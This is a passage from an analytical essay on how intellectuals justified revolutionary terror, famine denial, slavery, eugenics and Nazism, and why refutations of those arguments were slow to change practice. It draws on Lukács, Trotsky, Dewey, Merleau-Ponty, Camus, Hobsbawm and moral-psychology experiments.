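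The poet Lajos Kassák was astonished to find Lukács at the editorial table of a communist newspaper a few days after reading that communism had no ethical basis. Bell compares the change to a religious leap. Kis (2004), in *Lukács György dilemmája*, thinks that Lukács had reasons for it and had come to describe his dilemma differently.

The second essay, *Tactics and Ethics* (Lukács, 1919), supports Kis. In it, Lukács no longer allows that anyone can remain innocent by refusing to kill. He argues that each person must act as if the fate of the world depended on him. Whoever chooses communism is as responsible for everyone who dies for him in the struggle as if he had killed them himself, and whoever sides with capitalism is equally responsible for the next imperialist war.

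The description leaves out most of the choices people had. A Hungarian in 1919 could oppose both the next war and a dictatorship, as many social democrats did. Someone who fails to prevent a war is also less responsible for the deaths than someone who orders the shooting.

Lukács was more honest about the future than many later defenders. He wrote that no science could announce that the time for socialism had come, as an astronomer announces a comet, and that knowledge could show only possibilities. But he also said that a socialist who sees the possibility has "no choice and no hesitation." He did not explain why a possibility creates a duty, and it matters a great deal whether the chance is one in two or one in a thousand.

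Lukács ends by borrowing from the novels of Boris Savinkov, a Russian terrorist leader, to argue that murder is never permissible, and that only a person who fully admits this can commit a murder that is "truly — and tragically — moral." This condition restricts only the killer's feelings. The killer's anguish makes no difference to the victim, and an officer who shot communists could feel it too. Himmler congratulated his men on staying decent, while Lukács wanted the killer to accept his guilt, but both focused on the killer rather than the victim.

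Lukács became deputy commissar for education in the Hungarian Soviet Republic of 1919. In memoirs quoted by Monthly Review, the communist writer József Lengyel recalled discussions in which Lukács's circle decided that communists should take the sins of the world upon themselves to save it. Late in life, Lukács recalled that as a political commissar at the front he had eight soldiers shot because their battalion had run away.

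### Trotsky's reply to Kautsky

Karl Kautsky, the best-known Marxist theorist in Germany, attacked the Bolsheviks in *Terrorism and Communism* (1919). He argued that the working classes had become steadily more humane during the nineteenth century, and that revolutionaries from 1830 to 1871 had tried to spare lives while their enemies behaved brutally. Trotsky answered in 1920 with a book of the same title. According to *Trotsky's Brilliant Flame and Broken Reed* (Lande, 2004), Trotsky wanted to win over the European socialist parties to a one-party state with unlimited powers.

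Trotsky's strongest argument in *Terrorism and Communism* is that his critics are inconsistent. Kautsky had appealed to the sacredness of human life. Trotsky asks whether one may kill a murderer who raises his knife over a child, and whether slaves may rise against their masters. Anyone who says yes, or who supports any war, has accepted that killing can be right. Trotsky concludes that only a complete pacifist can condemn the Red Terror on principle.

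But killing the murderer saves the child, and people who approve of the killing would not approve of shooting the murderer's brother. Someone can accept a defensive war and still insist that soldiers must not kill prisoners.

Trotsky says the choice between prison and execution is a matter of expediency. He argues that people who expect the government to fall within months will not fear a ten-year sentence, so it has to shoot them. This was a reasonable point about armed conspirators in 1919. He adds that revolution, like war, "kills individuals, and intimidates thousands." But killing innocent people would frighten thousands just as much, so this reasoning does not require the government to find the guilty.

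He also had to explain how his terror differed from the tsar's. His first answer was that the tsar's police killed workers who were fighting for socialism, whereas the Soviet commissions, known as the Cheka, shot landlords, capitalists and generals. In fact, the Cheka also shot strikers and rebellious peasants. His second answer was that the workers were a rising class and the bourgeoisie a falling one, so the tsar's terror could only delay history, while the Red Terror hastened it. But like Schmitt's true leader, a rising class can be recognised only by its success, and by that test the Bolsheviks lost their justification when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

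Kautsky had also predicted that without a free press "bandits and adventurers" would attach themselves to the uncontrolled power of the state. Trotsky replied that France and America had the freest press and the most corruption, and that Party selection was dealing with such people better than any government ever had. He had a better case for censorship during the civil war, since a government under attack has reason to stop its enemies from publishing in its territory. But the censorship outlasted the war by more than sixty years. Stalin expelled Trotsky from the country in 1929, and a Soviet agent murdered him in 1940.

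### Duranty, Jones and the Webbs on the famine

Some Western writers defended Soviet policy by denying the harm it caused. In March 1933 Gareth Jones, a Welsh journalist who had advised the former prime minister David Lloyd George, left a train in eastern Ukraine and walked from village to village. Peasants told him that they had no bread and that people were dying. He announced in Berlin on 29 March that there was a famine.

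Two days later the *New York Times* printed a rebuttal by its Moscow correspondent, Walter Duranty, who had won a Pulitzer Prize the year before. Duranty wrote that there was no actual starvation, only "widespread mortality from diseases due to malnutrition." He also wrote that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs.

The distinction between starvation and malnutrition relies on a shifted definition, since a man so weak from hunger that typhus kills him has died because he had no food. The remark about the omelette belongs to a different argument, because excusing the deaths means accepting that they happened.

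Duranty objected, with some justification, that a forty-mile walk was a poor sample of a large country. Jones replied in a letter, which the newspaper printed in May, that he had also spoken to peasants from more than twenty villages and to between twenty and thirty consuls and diplomats, and had read letters from German colonists. He said that censorship had turned the Moscow correspondents into masters of euphemism. In September Duranty privately told a British diplomat that as many as ten million people might have died directly or indirectly from lack of food, which is more than most historians now estimate.

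Sidney and Beatrice Webb, British social researchers who had helped to found the London School of Economics, visited the Soviet Union in 1932. In *Soviet Communism: A New Civilisation?* (1935), which relied heavily on official documents, they admitted that harvests had partly failed, but doubted that there had been a famine and blamed peasants who had refused to sow or reap. Malcolm Muggeridge, the husband of Beatrice's niece, had reported the famine from Ukraine and the North Caucasus, so she had at least heard that account. The Webbs removed the question mark from the title for the second edition in 1937.

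The denials mattered because relief was possible. After the Soviet government admitted a famine in 1921, American relief workers fed about ten million people a day at their peak. In 1933 the government did not admit the famine, refused foreign help and kept exporting grain.

### The Dewey Commission

At three public trials in Moscow between 1936 and 1938, Old Bolsheviks confessed to plotting with Trotsky to murder Soviet leaders. Many foreign observers believed them, partly because they could not see why innocent men would confess.

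The American philosopher John Dewey headed an international commission that examined the charges against Trotsky. Novack (1965) writes that it held hearings in April 1937 at Coyoacán, Mexico, where Trotsky was living, and cleared him. Its members checked testimony against independent evidence. One defendant said he had met Trotsky's son in 1932 at the Hotel Bristol in Copenhagen, but the hotel had closed in 1917. Another said he had flown to Oslo in December 1935 to see Trotsky, but the airfield had recorded no foreign aircraft landing that month. The commission concluded that the first two trials were frame-ups.

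The Soviet government refused to take part, so nobody argued its side. Trotsky was also not fully candid. In the 1980s historians found letters showing that he and his son had been in contact with a bloc of opposition groups inside the Soviet Union in 1932, though such contact did not amount to a murder plot. The Soviet supreme court annulled most of the convictions in 1988, half a century after the commission's report.

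### Trotsky and Dewey on means and ends

By 1938 Trotsky was defending himself against former sympathisers as well as against Stalin. These critics reminded him that the Red Army had crushed a sailors' revolt at Kronstadt in 1921, and asked why the end justified the means for Lenin but not for Stalin. New Politics' *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours* presents his 1938 pamphlet as a reply to them.

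Trotsky, in *Their Morals and Ours*, defends a 1919 decree under which the Bolsheviks took the relatives of army commanders hostage to keep the commanders loyal. He accepts full responsibility for it and says it led to scarcely one execution. He denies that it resembled Stalin's arrest of opponents' children, because the purpose of the struggle was different. He argues that a slave-owner who uses cunning and violence to chain a slave is not the moral equal of a slave who uses them to break the chains.

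That is true, but the slave in his example acts against his owner. The decree threatened people for what a husband or father might do, so the comparison should be with a slave who locks up the owner's children. One can sympathise with the slave and still think he has wronged the children.

Near the end of the pamphlet, Trotsky argues that only the end can justify a means, but that the end must itself be justified, which it is if it increases people's power over nature and abolishes the power of some people over others. This general rule permits only what really leads to the liberation of mankind. Since workers must liberate themselves, it rules out deceiving them, staging false trials and teaching them to worship leaders. These prohibitions gave Trotsky a principled objection to Stalin.

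Dewey (1938), in *On Their Morals and Ours*, accepted more of Trotsky's argument than other critics did. He too thought that only consequences could justify a means. But he pointed out that "end" can mean either the result a person aims at or the result he gets. People who say that the end justifies the means usually let the aim justify the act and stop looking at what the act produces. Dewey argued that if Trotsky wanted means that "really" lead to liberation, he should have examined every possible means without deciding in advance which would work.

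Dewey complained that Trotsky deduced which means to use from a law of history, the class struggle. He compared this to a doctor who deduces the only possible treatment from a law of biology and sees no need to examine anything further. Even if class struggle were the law of history, this would not show that it leads to freedom. Class struggle can also take many forms, from strikes to shooting hostages, and only their results can show which of them help.

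The criticism is slightly unfair, because Trotsky does appeal to experience when he rejects assassination as a tactic, arguing that killing individual officials has not worked and cannot replace a mass movement. But he never tests violent revolution against experience in the same way, and treats it as the only route. By 1938 he had twenty years of evidence of its results, and he attributed the worst of them to Russia's backwardness and isolation.

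Trotsky meant to write a rejoinder, but according to Novack other work prevented him. Victor Serge, who had served the Bolsheviks before Stalin deported him, wrote a criticism in 1940, *Unpublished Manuscript on Their Morals and Ours*. Its translator notes that Serge admitted even the Bolshevism of the heroic years contained germs of Stalinism. The manuscript was not published in any language until 2015.

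Dewey's argument does not rule out terror in principle. If someone could show that shooting hostages leads to liberation, Dewey would need another reason to oppose it. He put the burden of proof on those who shot hostages, and none of them had met it.

### Merleau-Ponty on guilt by results

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty returned to the Moscow trials after the Second World War. He centred his case on Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik who had opposed forced collectivisation and whom Stalin had shot in March 1938. At his trial Bukharin accepted general responsibility for the opposition, but denied being a spy or plotting to kill Lenin. Merleau-Ponty (1947), in *Humanism and Terror*, did not investigate whether Bukharin had organised a conspiracy or whether his death was necessary. He wanted to understand how an honest man could be guilty:

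1. Nobody can foresee the results of political action, so every political act is a bet.
2. History judges people by results and not only by intentions.
3. If Bukharin's opposition had succeeded, it would have weakened the country that later had to fight Hitler.
4. So he could be guilty although he meant no harm.

French readers in 1947 knew a case that seemed to fit. In 1940 a sensible person might have expected Germany to win, and some who collaborated said they were trying to protect France. When Germany lost, French courts shot hundreds of collaborators, and most French people approved.

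The argument is hard to dispute in the abstract, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought it might even sound banal until Merleau-Ponty applied it to particular cases. The Harvard Crimson summarised the second premise as the idea that a person remains responsible even if what he counted on betrays him. A careful driver who kills a child who runs into the road may feel responsible in this way for the rest of his life, but no decent court would hang him. *Once again about the Notion of Political Responsibility in Humanism and Terror* objects to the same step, which makes people guilty of results they could not have foreseen or that were the opposite of what they intended.

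The comparison with collaborators is also weaker than it looks, because the worst of them had handed Jews and members of the Resistance to the Germans, which was wrong whoever won the war.

The third premise conflicts with the chronology. Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, more than three years after Bukharin's death, so his judges could not have known the result that was supposed to make him guilty. If results are the standard, Merleau-Ponty's argument would also have justified putting Stalin on trial, and on stronger grounds. Stalin had most of the Red Army's senior commanders shot shortly before the war, made a pact with Hitler in 1939 and ignored warnings of the invasion.

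### Koestler, Camus and Aron

Merleau-Ponty was partly answering *Darkness at Noon* (1940), a novel by Arthur Koestler, who had left the German Communist Party in 1938. Its hero, Rubashov, is an old Bolshevik whose interrogators persuade him to confess to crimes he did not commit as a last service to the Party. In his diary he recalls that the leader had an agricultural expert and thirty colleagues shot for preferring nitrate fertiliser to potash. Rubashov reasons that history will absolve the leader if he was right about potash. This makes the guilt of the executed men depend on which fertiliser was better, a question they could have helped settle had they lived.

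Merleau-Ponty complained that Rubashov was a poor Marxist because he imagined history as a machine that ran by itself. For Marx, people made history and its outcome was open. Aragüés (2018), in *Merleau-Ponty y el estalinismo*, describes Merleau-Ponty's basic thesis as the humanist character of Marxism. Merleau-Ponty's may be the better reading of Marx, but if the outcome of history is open, there is no guarantee that the victims' deaths will achieve anything.

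The novelist Albert Camus gave a different answer in *The Rebel* (1951). He granted that the end may justify the means, but argued that the means must also justify the end. He admired Ivan Kalyayev, a terrorist in Savinkov's group who in 1905 refused to throw his bomb at a grand duke's carriage because there were children in it. Kalyayev killed the grand duke two days later and accepted execution. Camus drew two limits from this case. Some people must never be killed, and anyone who kills must be ready to give up his own life. The second condition limits how many people anyone can kill, since each killer has only one life to give. But it does not make the killing right, because a fanatic who blows up a market may also be glad to die.

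Camus's critics in Jean-Paul Sartre's magazine *Les Temps modernes* accused him of standing outside history and deserting the oppressed. By editing a Resistance newspaper during the occupation, Camus had at least shown that a person can fight while accepting limits.

Raymond Aron, a sociologist and an old friend of Sartre's, attacked the idea of historical necessity in *The Opium of the Intellectuals* (1955). He said that events look inevitable only afterwards and that nobody can claim to know how history will end. Even if capitalism were bound to collapse, he argued, a classless society need not replace it. He also objected that intellectuals criticised the democracies for their failings but judged communism by what it promised.

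By then Merleau-Ponty no longer thought that the Soviet Union deserved a special allowance for its aims. In January 1950 he and Sartre wrote that there is no socialism where one citizen in twenty is in a camp, an estimate that now looks too high, but they still placed the Soviet Union on the side of those fighting exploitation. The Korean War, which began that June, led him to abandon his wait-and-see position. In *Adventures of the Dialectic* (1955) he wrote that revolutions are "true as movements and false as regimes," meaning that revolutionaries become another ruling group once they hold power.

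### Hobsbawm's answer in 1994

The British historian Eric Hobsbawm joined the Communist Party in 1936 and stayed until it dissolved. Michael Ignatieff interviewed him on BBC television on 24 October 1994, after Hobsbawm had published his history of the twentieth century, and asked whether knowing in 1934 that millions were dying in the Soviet Union would have changed his commitment.

Hobsbawm first called this an academic question that he could not answer as a historian, then said "Probably not." He explained that in an age of mass murder, the chance of a new world being born in great suffering would still have been worth backing. He thought the sacrifices had been excessive, but said he could judge them so because the Soviet Union had not turned out to be the beginning of a world revolution. Hobsbawm answered "Yes" when Ignatieff then asked whether the loss of fifteen or twenty million people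 might have been justified if the radiant tomorrow had actually come.

People often quote only the last answer, which makes it sound like approval of what Stalin did. But the question was hypothetical, and Hobsbawm had just said that the sacrifices were too great. He also spoke of a chance rather than a certainty, so his position was more careful than the Party's had been.

Hobsbawm did not say how large the chance of a new world was, or how much of it depended on the famine and the executions. The famine may well have made that world less likely, because collectivisation left Soviet farms so unproductive that the country was importing grain by the 1970s. In 1934 Hobsbawm was a schoolboy in London, and the people whose lives he would have risked were Ukrainian and Kazakh peasants who had never agreed to it.

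## Whom the arguments persuaded, and whether education protected them

Hobsbawm joined the Communist Party as a Cambridge student, Schmitt was a professor of law, and Holmes had sat on the Supreme Court for more than twenty years when he wrote his opinion in Carrie Buck's case. Their education plainly did not stop them. It is harder to say whether arguments persuaded them, because people who already want a policy welcome reasons for it, and those reasons can then be mistaken for the cause of their support.

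Dates help show whether an argument changed minds or defended what people already wanted. In the first case, support for the practice should grow after the argument appears. In the second, the argument should appear when someone attacks the practice, and support should rise and fall with something else, such as cotton profits.

### Why Southerners wrote in defence of slavery

Virginians had owned slaves for about two centuries when Thomas Dew published his defence of slavery in 1832, so he did not persuade them to begin. William Lloyd Garrison started his abolitionist newspaper in January 1831, and Nat Turner led a slave revolt in Virginia that August. The state legislature spent part of the following winter debating whether to end slavery, and Dew wrote his defence as a review of that debate.

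Southern writers also relied mostly on existing arguments. Tise's *Proslavery* traced their case to conservative New England. According to the reviews in TCU's *Proslavery*, he examined 91 tracts published between 1701 and 1865 and found that the arguments hardly changed. He dated the South's own proslavery ideology to the five years after 1835, when abolitionists began mailing pamphlets to the South. Slaveholders therefore took up old arguments when they needed them, as one would expect if they were rationalising. However, the evidence for Northern origins comes largely from the lives of 275 clergymen, and one reviewer objects that such highly educated men cannot represent ordinary Americans.

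Daly (2002), in *When Slavery Was Called Freedom*, warns against reading too much into the date. Revivalist religion and the cotton boom matured in the South at about the same time, and he thinks they would have produced a new moral outlook there even without abolitionist writing. He also found that North and South drew opposite conclusions from the same evangelical premises. If so, the premises alone cannot explain why either side reached its conclusion.

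Before the mid-1830s, leading Southerners often said that slavery was wrong or could not last. Grynaviski and Munger (2014), in *Did southerners favor slavery?*, argue that Whig politicians in search of a campaign issue then linked such statements to slave revolts, after which no Southern politician could risk making them. Some planters may then have changed their minds, while others may only have stopped voicing their doubts. They had seldom freed anyone because of these doubts.

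The proslavery writers did not expect to convert their critics. *A Southern Stewardship* (Faust 1979) quotes George Frederick Holmes, who admitted in 1843 that nothing he could say would reduce the fanaticism of the abolitionists and that he was writing for the South. Faust thinks that these writers, mostly professors, ministers and journalists, wanted standing in a society that cared little for books. The novelist William Gilmore Simms compared intellectual work in the South to "drawing water in a sieve." By defending slavery, the region's most important institution, they could show that the region needed them. One of them, Beverley Tucker, remarked in an 1850 letter how well his ambition and his convictions coincided.

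Faust rejects two older explanations of proslavery writing because she found little evidence for them. One was that planters needed to win over white people who owned no slaves, but she found little open class resentment. The other was that planters felt guilty, but their private papers show little guilt. Her own account explains why a neglected professor would write, though it fits Hammond less well, since he had married into a fortune and become governor of South Carolina. It also does little to explain why anyone agreed with him.

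Other historians take the arguments more seriously as philosophy. Fox-Genovese (2005), in *The Mind of the Master Class*, written with her husband, Eugene Genovese, presents the slaveholding intellectuals as learned participants in a transatlantic debate about free labour. The couple later claimed that white Southerners in general accepted "Slavery in the Abstract," the belief that some kind of servitude is best for all workers, whatever their race. Kilbride (2009), in *Review of Slavery in White and Black*, accepts that Southerners sincerely thought slaves better off than factory workers, but he finds the wider claim unproven. Hardly any slaveholder proposed to enslave poor white people, and John Adger, a minister the couple cited as evidence, had explicitly denied that Southerners would do so. According to The New York Review of Books, their earlier book has a similar weakness because it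 uses the same handful of writers to represent the whole planter class.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A man may write because abolitionists have attacked him, hope his neighbours will admire him for it, and also believe what he writes. But his motives don't show whether his readers changed their minds.

### What happened when the cotton moved west

In *Tell Me What You Grow, and I'll Tell You What You Think*, the economists Masera and Rosenberg (2020) tested whether support for slavery followed its profits. They ranked Southern counties by how well their land suited cotton rather than wheat. As settlers opened better cotton land in the west between 1810 and 1860, an older county could fall in the ranking even though its own soil had not changed. Planters there then moved away or sold slaves westward.

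In the median county, the slide was large enough to lower support for slavery by 11 to 15 percentage points, measured by congressmen's votes and the Democratic share of the vote. The departure of slaveholders accounted for at most about 30 per cent of this fall, so most of it came from people who stayed, even though the verses in Leviticus cited to defend slavery had not changed.

This seems to count against the idea that arguments persuaded people, but evidence from newspapers complicates it. In a collection of 282 newspapers, the proslavery ones printed about 60 per cent fewer words about slavery when the ranking of a typical circulation area fell. In *Identity Politics*, Rosenberg infers that planters had paid for persuasion as well as loyalty, by influencing the press and offering white labourers better wages. If so, arguments may have worked as long as someone with an interest in slavery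 kept repeating them. Votes are also an indirect measure of support for slavery, since many Whigs owned slaves and people could vote for a Democrat because of tariffs or banks.

### Students, physicians and the officials at Wannsee

The figures that people usually quote about educated Nazis are accurate as far as they go, but each needs a comparison.

In July 1931, eighteen months before Hitler became chancellor, a Nazi won the chairmanship of Germany's national student union. In student council elections the previous winter, Nazi candidates took roughly a third of the votes, compared with 18 per cent for the party in the national election of September 1930. The student vote is the strongest of the figures as evidence of conviction, because a student gained little by voting Nazi when the party was out of power.

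Student support for the Nazis does not show that studying made people Nazis. Students were young, mostly male and mostly middle-class, and few came from the working-class families that voted for the Social Democrats or the Communists. They should be compared with men of the same age, class and religion who had not gone to university. Religion matters because Catholics were much less likely than Protestants to vote for Hitler.

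The historian Michael Kater estimated that about 49 per cent of German physicians belonged to the Nazi Party by 1945. *Historical analysis of the directors of university institutes of pharmacology in Germany* cites this estimate and adds that recent work suggests a higher share. It puts proven membership among the directors of pharmacology institutes at 63 per cent, with no information about the others.

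About one German in ten belonged to the Party by the end of the war, but that share is of the whole population, including children, and women seldom joined. A fairer comparison for doctors is with men of the same age in other professions that depended on the state, such as law and teaching, where historians generally find lower membership. The Nazi doctors' league had only about 2,800 members in January 1933, roughly one doctor in twenty, so most doctors who joined the Party did so after that, when membership could help a career. The regime also drove out the Jewish doctors, which raised the share of members among those who remained. But even institute directors did not have to join. Wolfgang Heubner in Berlin and Konrad Schübel in Erlangen ran their institutes from 1933 to 1945 without becoming members.

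Fifteen officials met at Wannsee, a suburb of Berlin, on 20 January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Eight of them held doctorates, mostly in law. Senior German civil servants normally needed legal training, so the relevant comparison is with the men who held similar posts before 1933, many of whom also had doctorates in law. The SS had already shot several hundred thousand Jews by then, and nobody at the meeting was debating whether to kill.

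Education did not reliably protect people against Nazism, since a third of student voters chose the Nazis when they were free to choose someone else. These numbers do not show that education made people more likely to support Hitler.

### Why intellectuals backed Stalin

Czesław Miłosz, a Polish poet, served communist Poland as a diplomat until he defected in Paris in 1951. In *The Captive Mind* (1953) he described four writers he knew who had accepted the new regime. He compared Marxism to a pill in a Polish novel that makes people serene and indifferent to philosophical worries. He thought it had this effect on intellectuals who felt useless and alone, because it gave them an account of where history was going and work to do in it. Others conformed in public but kept private reservations, and came to enjoy hiding them as a kind of skill. Miłosz called this Ketman, a word he took from a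 French account of how people in Persia hid their religious beliefs.

Two other Polish writers, Zbigniew Herbert and Gustaw Herling-Grudziński, thought Miłosz's account too flattering to the intellectuals he described, and attributed most of their conduct to fear and ambition. They had a point, since a Polish writer who refused to conform could lose his income or go to prison. But that fear cannot explain why communism had admirers in London or New York.

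In *Political Pilgrims* (1981), the sociologist Paul Hollander studied admiring Western intellectuals who travelled to the Soviet Union, China and Cuba between 1928 and 1978. He argued that they were already estranged from their own societies and looking for a better one when they went. Their hosts then showed them model farms and treated them as important people. The dates support his view that the enthusiasts were responding to conditions at home. Western enthusiasm for Soviet communism grew in the early 1930s, when banks were failing and a quarter of American workers had no job, while millions of Soviet peasants were starving.

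But Hollander chose people who came back impressed, which makes his explanation look better than it is. The French novelist André Gide was as critical of his own society as any of them, yet after the Soviet government received him lavishly in 1936, he published a book about the conformity and poverty he had seen. George Orwell was at least as estranged and never admired Stalin. Estrangement may have been common among the admirers without distinguishing them from other intellectuals. The same doubt applies to Faust's neglected professors, since many neglected professors wrote nothing about slavery.

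### Experiments on reasoning and moral judgment

Historians cannot find out what would have happened in 1832 without Dew, but psychologists can test what sways people's judgment by giving them the same problem in different forms. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared 324 philosophers who had graduate degrees with 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities. Everyone judged pairs of cases. In one case a person saves five people by pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley, and in the other by turning the trolley onto a track where it kills one man. People who saw the pushing case first were more likely to rate the two acts alike. The order swayed the philosophers as much as everyone else, and it even affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. In a second study, published in 2015, the effect was no smaller among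 philosophers who said they were experts on these cases.

The cases are deliberately hard, and a philosopher who wavers over trolley problems may be firm about slavery. It is more disturbing that people with years of training chose a principle to fit a judgment that had an accidental cause.

Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (first circulated in 2013), tested whether skill with numbers helps. They showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results for a skin cream:

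| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Participants in an experiment saw how many people improved or got worse with and without a cream. Most concluded that the cream worked because the largest number, 223, was for users who improved. But 75 per cent of users improved, against 84 per cent of non-users. People who were good with numbers got this right more often, whatever their politics. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on whether banning concealed handguns cut crime. Here the numerate did better mainly when the right answer suited their party, so the most numerate Democrats and Republicans disagreed most.

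Later studies have not supported this finding, which people have often cited as evidence that education makes motivated reasoning worse. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication in Sweden and did not find that numeracy widened the gap. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. If there is no association, numerical ability does not reduce the bias either. Edward Jarvis could do the arithmetic as well in 1842 as in 1844. The difference was that he went back to the returns for each town.

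In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (2018), Matthew Stanley and colleagues had participants choose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. Reasons against it made people switch more often, but the effect was small, and in every condition most people kept their first answer. Participants also rated the reasons on their own side as better. Keeping one's first answer isn't necessarily a fault in a dilemma with a good case on each side, but the lopsided ratings are more suspicious, because the quality of a reason should not depend on which option the reader picked.

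Arguments sometimes change what people do. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts for food that 495 of the students had bought on campus. Among purchases of $4.99 or more, the share that included meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

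They repeated the study with 730 students, who read an argument for vegetarianism and discussed it for fifty minutes. Meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of their larger purchases, but held steady among students who had not had the lesson. Half of the class had also watched film of factory farms, and they were no more likely than the others to call eating meat from such farms unethical. This suggests the reading and discussion accounted for much of the effect, though it remained unclear from the receipts whether the film had some further effect on purchases.

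The studies differ in ways that may explain the results. The students spent longer on the question and discussed it with one another, and many had probably never taken a position that they would have to abandon. Choosing a sandwich without meat is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a plantation. The students' teachers may have impressed them as much as the argument did, and a good lecturer for the other side might have changed their minds back.

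Holding the right principle does not guarantee acting on it either, and Jefferson was not unusual in this respect. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed American professors and found that 60 per cent of ethicists thought it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, against 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. The difference in behaviour was much smaller, with 37 per cent of the ethicists reporting that they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, against 45 per cent of the non-philosophers.

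### Huckleberry Finn and Himmler

Feeling can perhaps correct bad reasoning, a possibility Jonathan Bennett examined in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps a slave named Jim escape down the Mississippi. Huck never questions slavery, and he feels guilty because he thinks he is robbing Jim's owner, who has done him no harm. He sets out to report Jim, but when two men looking for runaways ask who is on the raft, he lies to protect him. He then decides he is too weak to do right. Bennett describes this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which sympathy wins.

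Himmler followed his bad morality rather than his sympathies. Bennett took the Posen speech, in which Himmler praised men who had killed and stayed decent, as evidence that he felt some sympathy for his victims and thought it his duty to overcome it. Bennett judged the American theologian Jonathan Edwards more harshly still. Edwards had preached that God would torment the damned for ever and that the saved would not pity them, and Bennett could find no sign that the doctrine troubled Edwards.

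Bennett advised people to check their principles against their sympathies and to change the principles when the strain is great. He did not conclude that people should always follow their feelings, because principles protect people from acting badly when their sympathies are absent, and a parent has to hold down a frightened child for an injection. The difficulty with this advice is that the parent feels the strain too. Huck's principle gives way because it rests only on a false belief about what Jim is, whereas the parent's rests on a true belief about the disease.

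The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck acts on more than impulse. After days of talking with Jim on the raft, he has come to see him as a person, though he has no theory to support this view. On this reading, a kind of knowledge corrected Huck, and other people could have acquired it in the same way. Himmler was objecting to this knowledge when he complained about Germans who each knew one decent Jew.

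Sympathy fails when it goes to the wrong person. Binding asked his readers to pity the families and nurses of disabled patients as well as the patients themselves, and Himmler asked the SS to feel for its own men. Ordinary kindness can also be misdirected. Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995) had participants listen to a gravely ill girl, then let them move her up a waiting list ahead of children in greater need, whom they had not heard. Of those who had tried to imagine how she felt, 73 per cent moved her up, compared with 33 per cent of those who had tried to stay objective.

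People may also sympathize with an enslaved person and still accept slavery in principle. In *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape, yet he is shocked when Tom Sawyer, a boy with a good upbringing, offers to help steal him. Twain published the novel two decades after emancipation, so it is a shrewd illustration of this attitude rather than evidence from the period.

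## Why the refutations were slow to prevail

Before a good reply to a bad argument can change anything, someone has to work it out and publish it, and it has to reach people who can act on it. Those people then have to accept it and act, perhaps at the risk of losing money, office or friends. The table separates the wait for a reply from these later stages.

| Argument | Made | Answered | Practice ended |
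|---|---|---|---|
| The Bible approves of slaveholding (Stringfellow) | 1841 | 1845 (Wayland) | 1865 |
| The census shows that freedom drives Black people insane | 1842 | 1844 (Jarvis) | 1865 |
| Sterilisation will nearly remove defects in one generation (Davenport) | 1912 | 1917 (Punnett) | 1970s |
| Incurable patients cost too much to keep alive (Hoche) | 1920 | 1931 (Bumke) | 1945 |
| Carrie Buck came from three generations of "imbeciles" (Holmes) | 1927 | 1985 (Lombardo) | 1970s |
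| Old Bolsheviks plotted murder with Trotsky (the Moscow prosecutors) | 1936 | 1937 (Dewey Commission) | 1953 |

Four of the six arguments had an answer within five years, and Janney answered Smith's speech of August 1849 in the same month. In five of the six cases, the practice continued for at least fourteen years after the answer. The exception is Holmes's claim about the Buck family. The school records that disproved it already existed in 1927, but nobody with an interest in finding them looked, and Lombardo published them eleven years after Virginia had repealed its sterilization law.

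These dates need some care because each answer removes one argument but leaves the defender with others, and some answers are incomplete. Wayland never fully explained the apostles' silence, and Punnett disproved only the claim about speed. The biblical argument was also much older than Stringfellow. In 1701 John Saffin, a Massachusetts judge, cited Abraham's servants in reply to an antislavery pamphlet by another judge, Samuel Sewall.

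Nor did most of these practices end because their defenders gave in. Union armies ended American slavery, Allied armies ended the Nazi killings, and the Soviet terror subsided when Stalin died. Bumke had given his answer eight years before the killing of patients began. So the last column does not measure how long it took to persuade people, many of whom never were persuaded.

### What held the refutations back

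Some refutations never reached the people they were meant for. In the summer of 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society posted thousands of papers to ministers and other prominent people in the South. On the night of 29 July a group of men broke into the Charleston post office and took sacks of these papers, which they burned the next night in front of a large crowd. Amos Kendall, the postmaster general, told Southern postmasters that he could not order them to hold back such mail but would not condemn them for doing it. In 1836 Congress made it illegal for postmasters to detain mail, but Southern postmasters largely ignored the law.

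From May 1836 to December 1844, the House of Representatives set aside every petition about slavery without printing or discussing it. Opponents called this the gag rule, and John Quincy Adams fought it until the House dropped it.

Calhoun wanted the Senate to refuse to receive abolitionist petitions at all. Some colleagues preferred to send them to a committee and defeat the abolitionists by argument. In the speech that Teaching American History reprints, Calhoun answered that the House had tried this a year earlier and abolition had only advanced faster. He said even the most unquestionable right "may be rendered doubtful" once people admit it is open to controversy.

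He was probably right about the psychology, since people who hear a debate tend to infer that there are two sides. But his reasoning would protect any arrangement that suits the people in charge. George III had refused to receive the American colonists' last petition in 1775, and few senators would have called that the right way to treat a grievance. The policy also hurt the South. Many Northerners who had cared little about slavery resented losing the right to petition, and the number of petitions grew.

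Even where nobody interfered, refuting a claim took more work than making it. Janney wrote that he could not be expected to reply in full to a speech of five or six hours on which few people had taken notes, so he would keep to the most prominent points. Listeners impressed by some other point could still think it unanswered. Anyone could repeat the census rate of 1 in 144 after hearing it once, but Jarvis could show what was wrong with it only by going through the returns town by town. The best a critic can do is find a premise that the rest depends on, as Janney did with Smith's definition.

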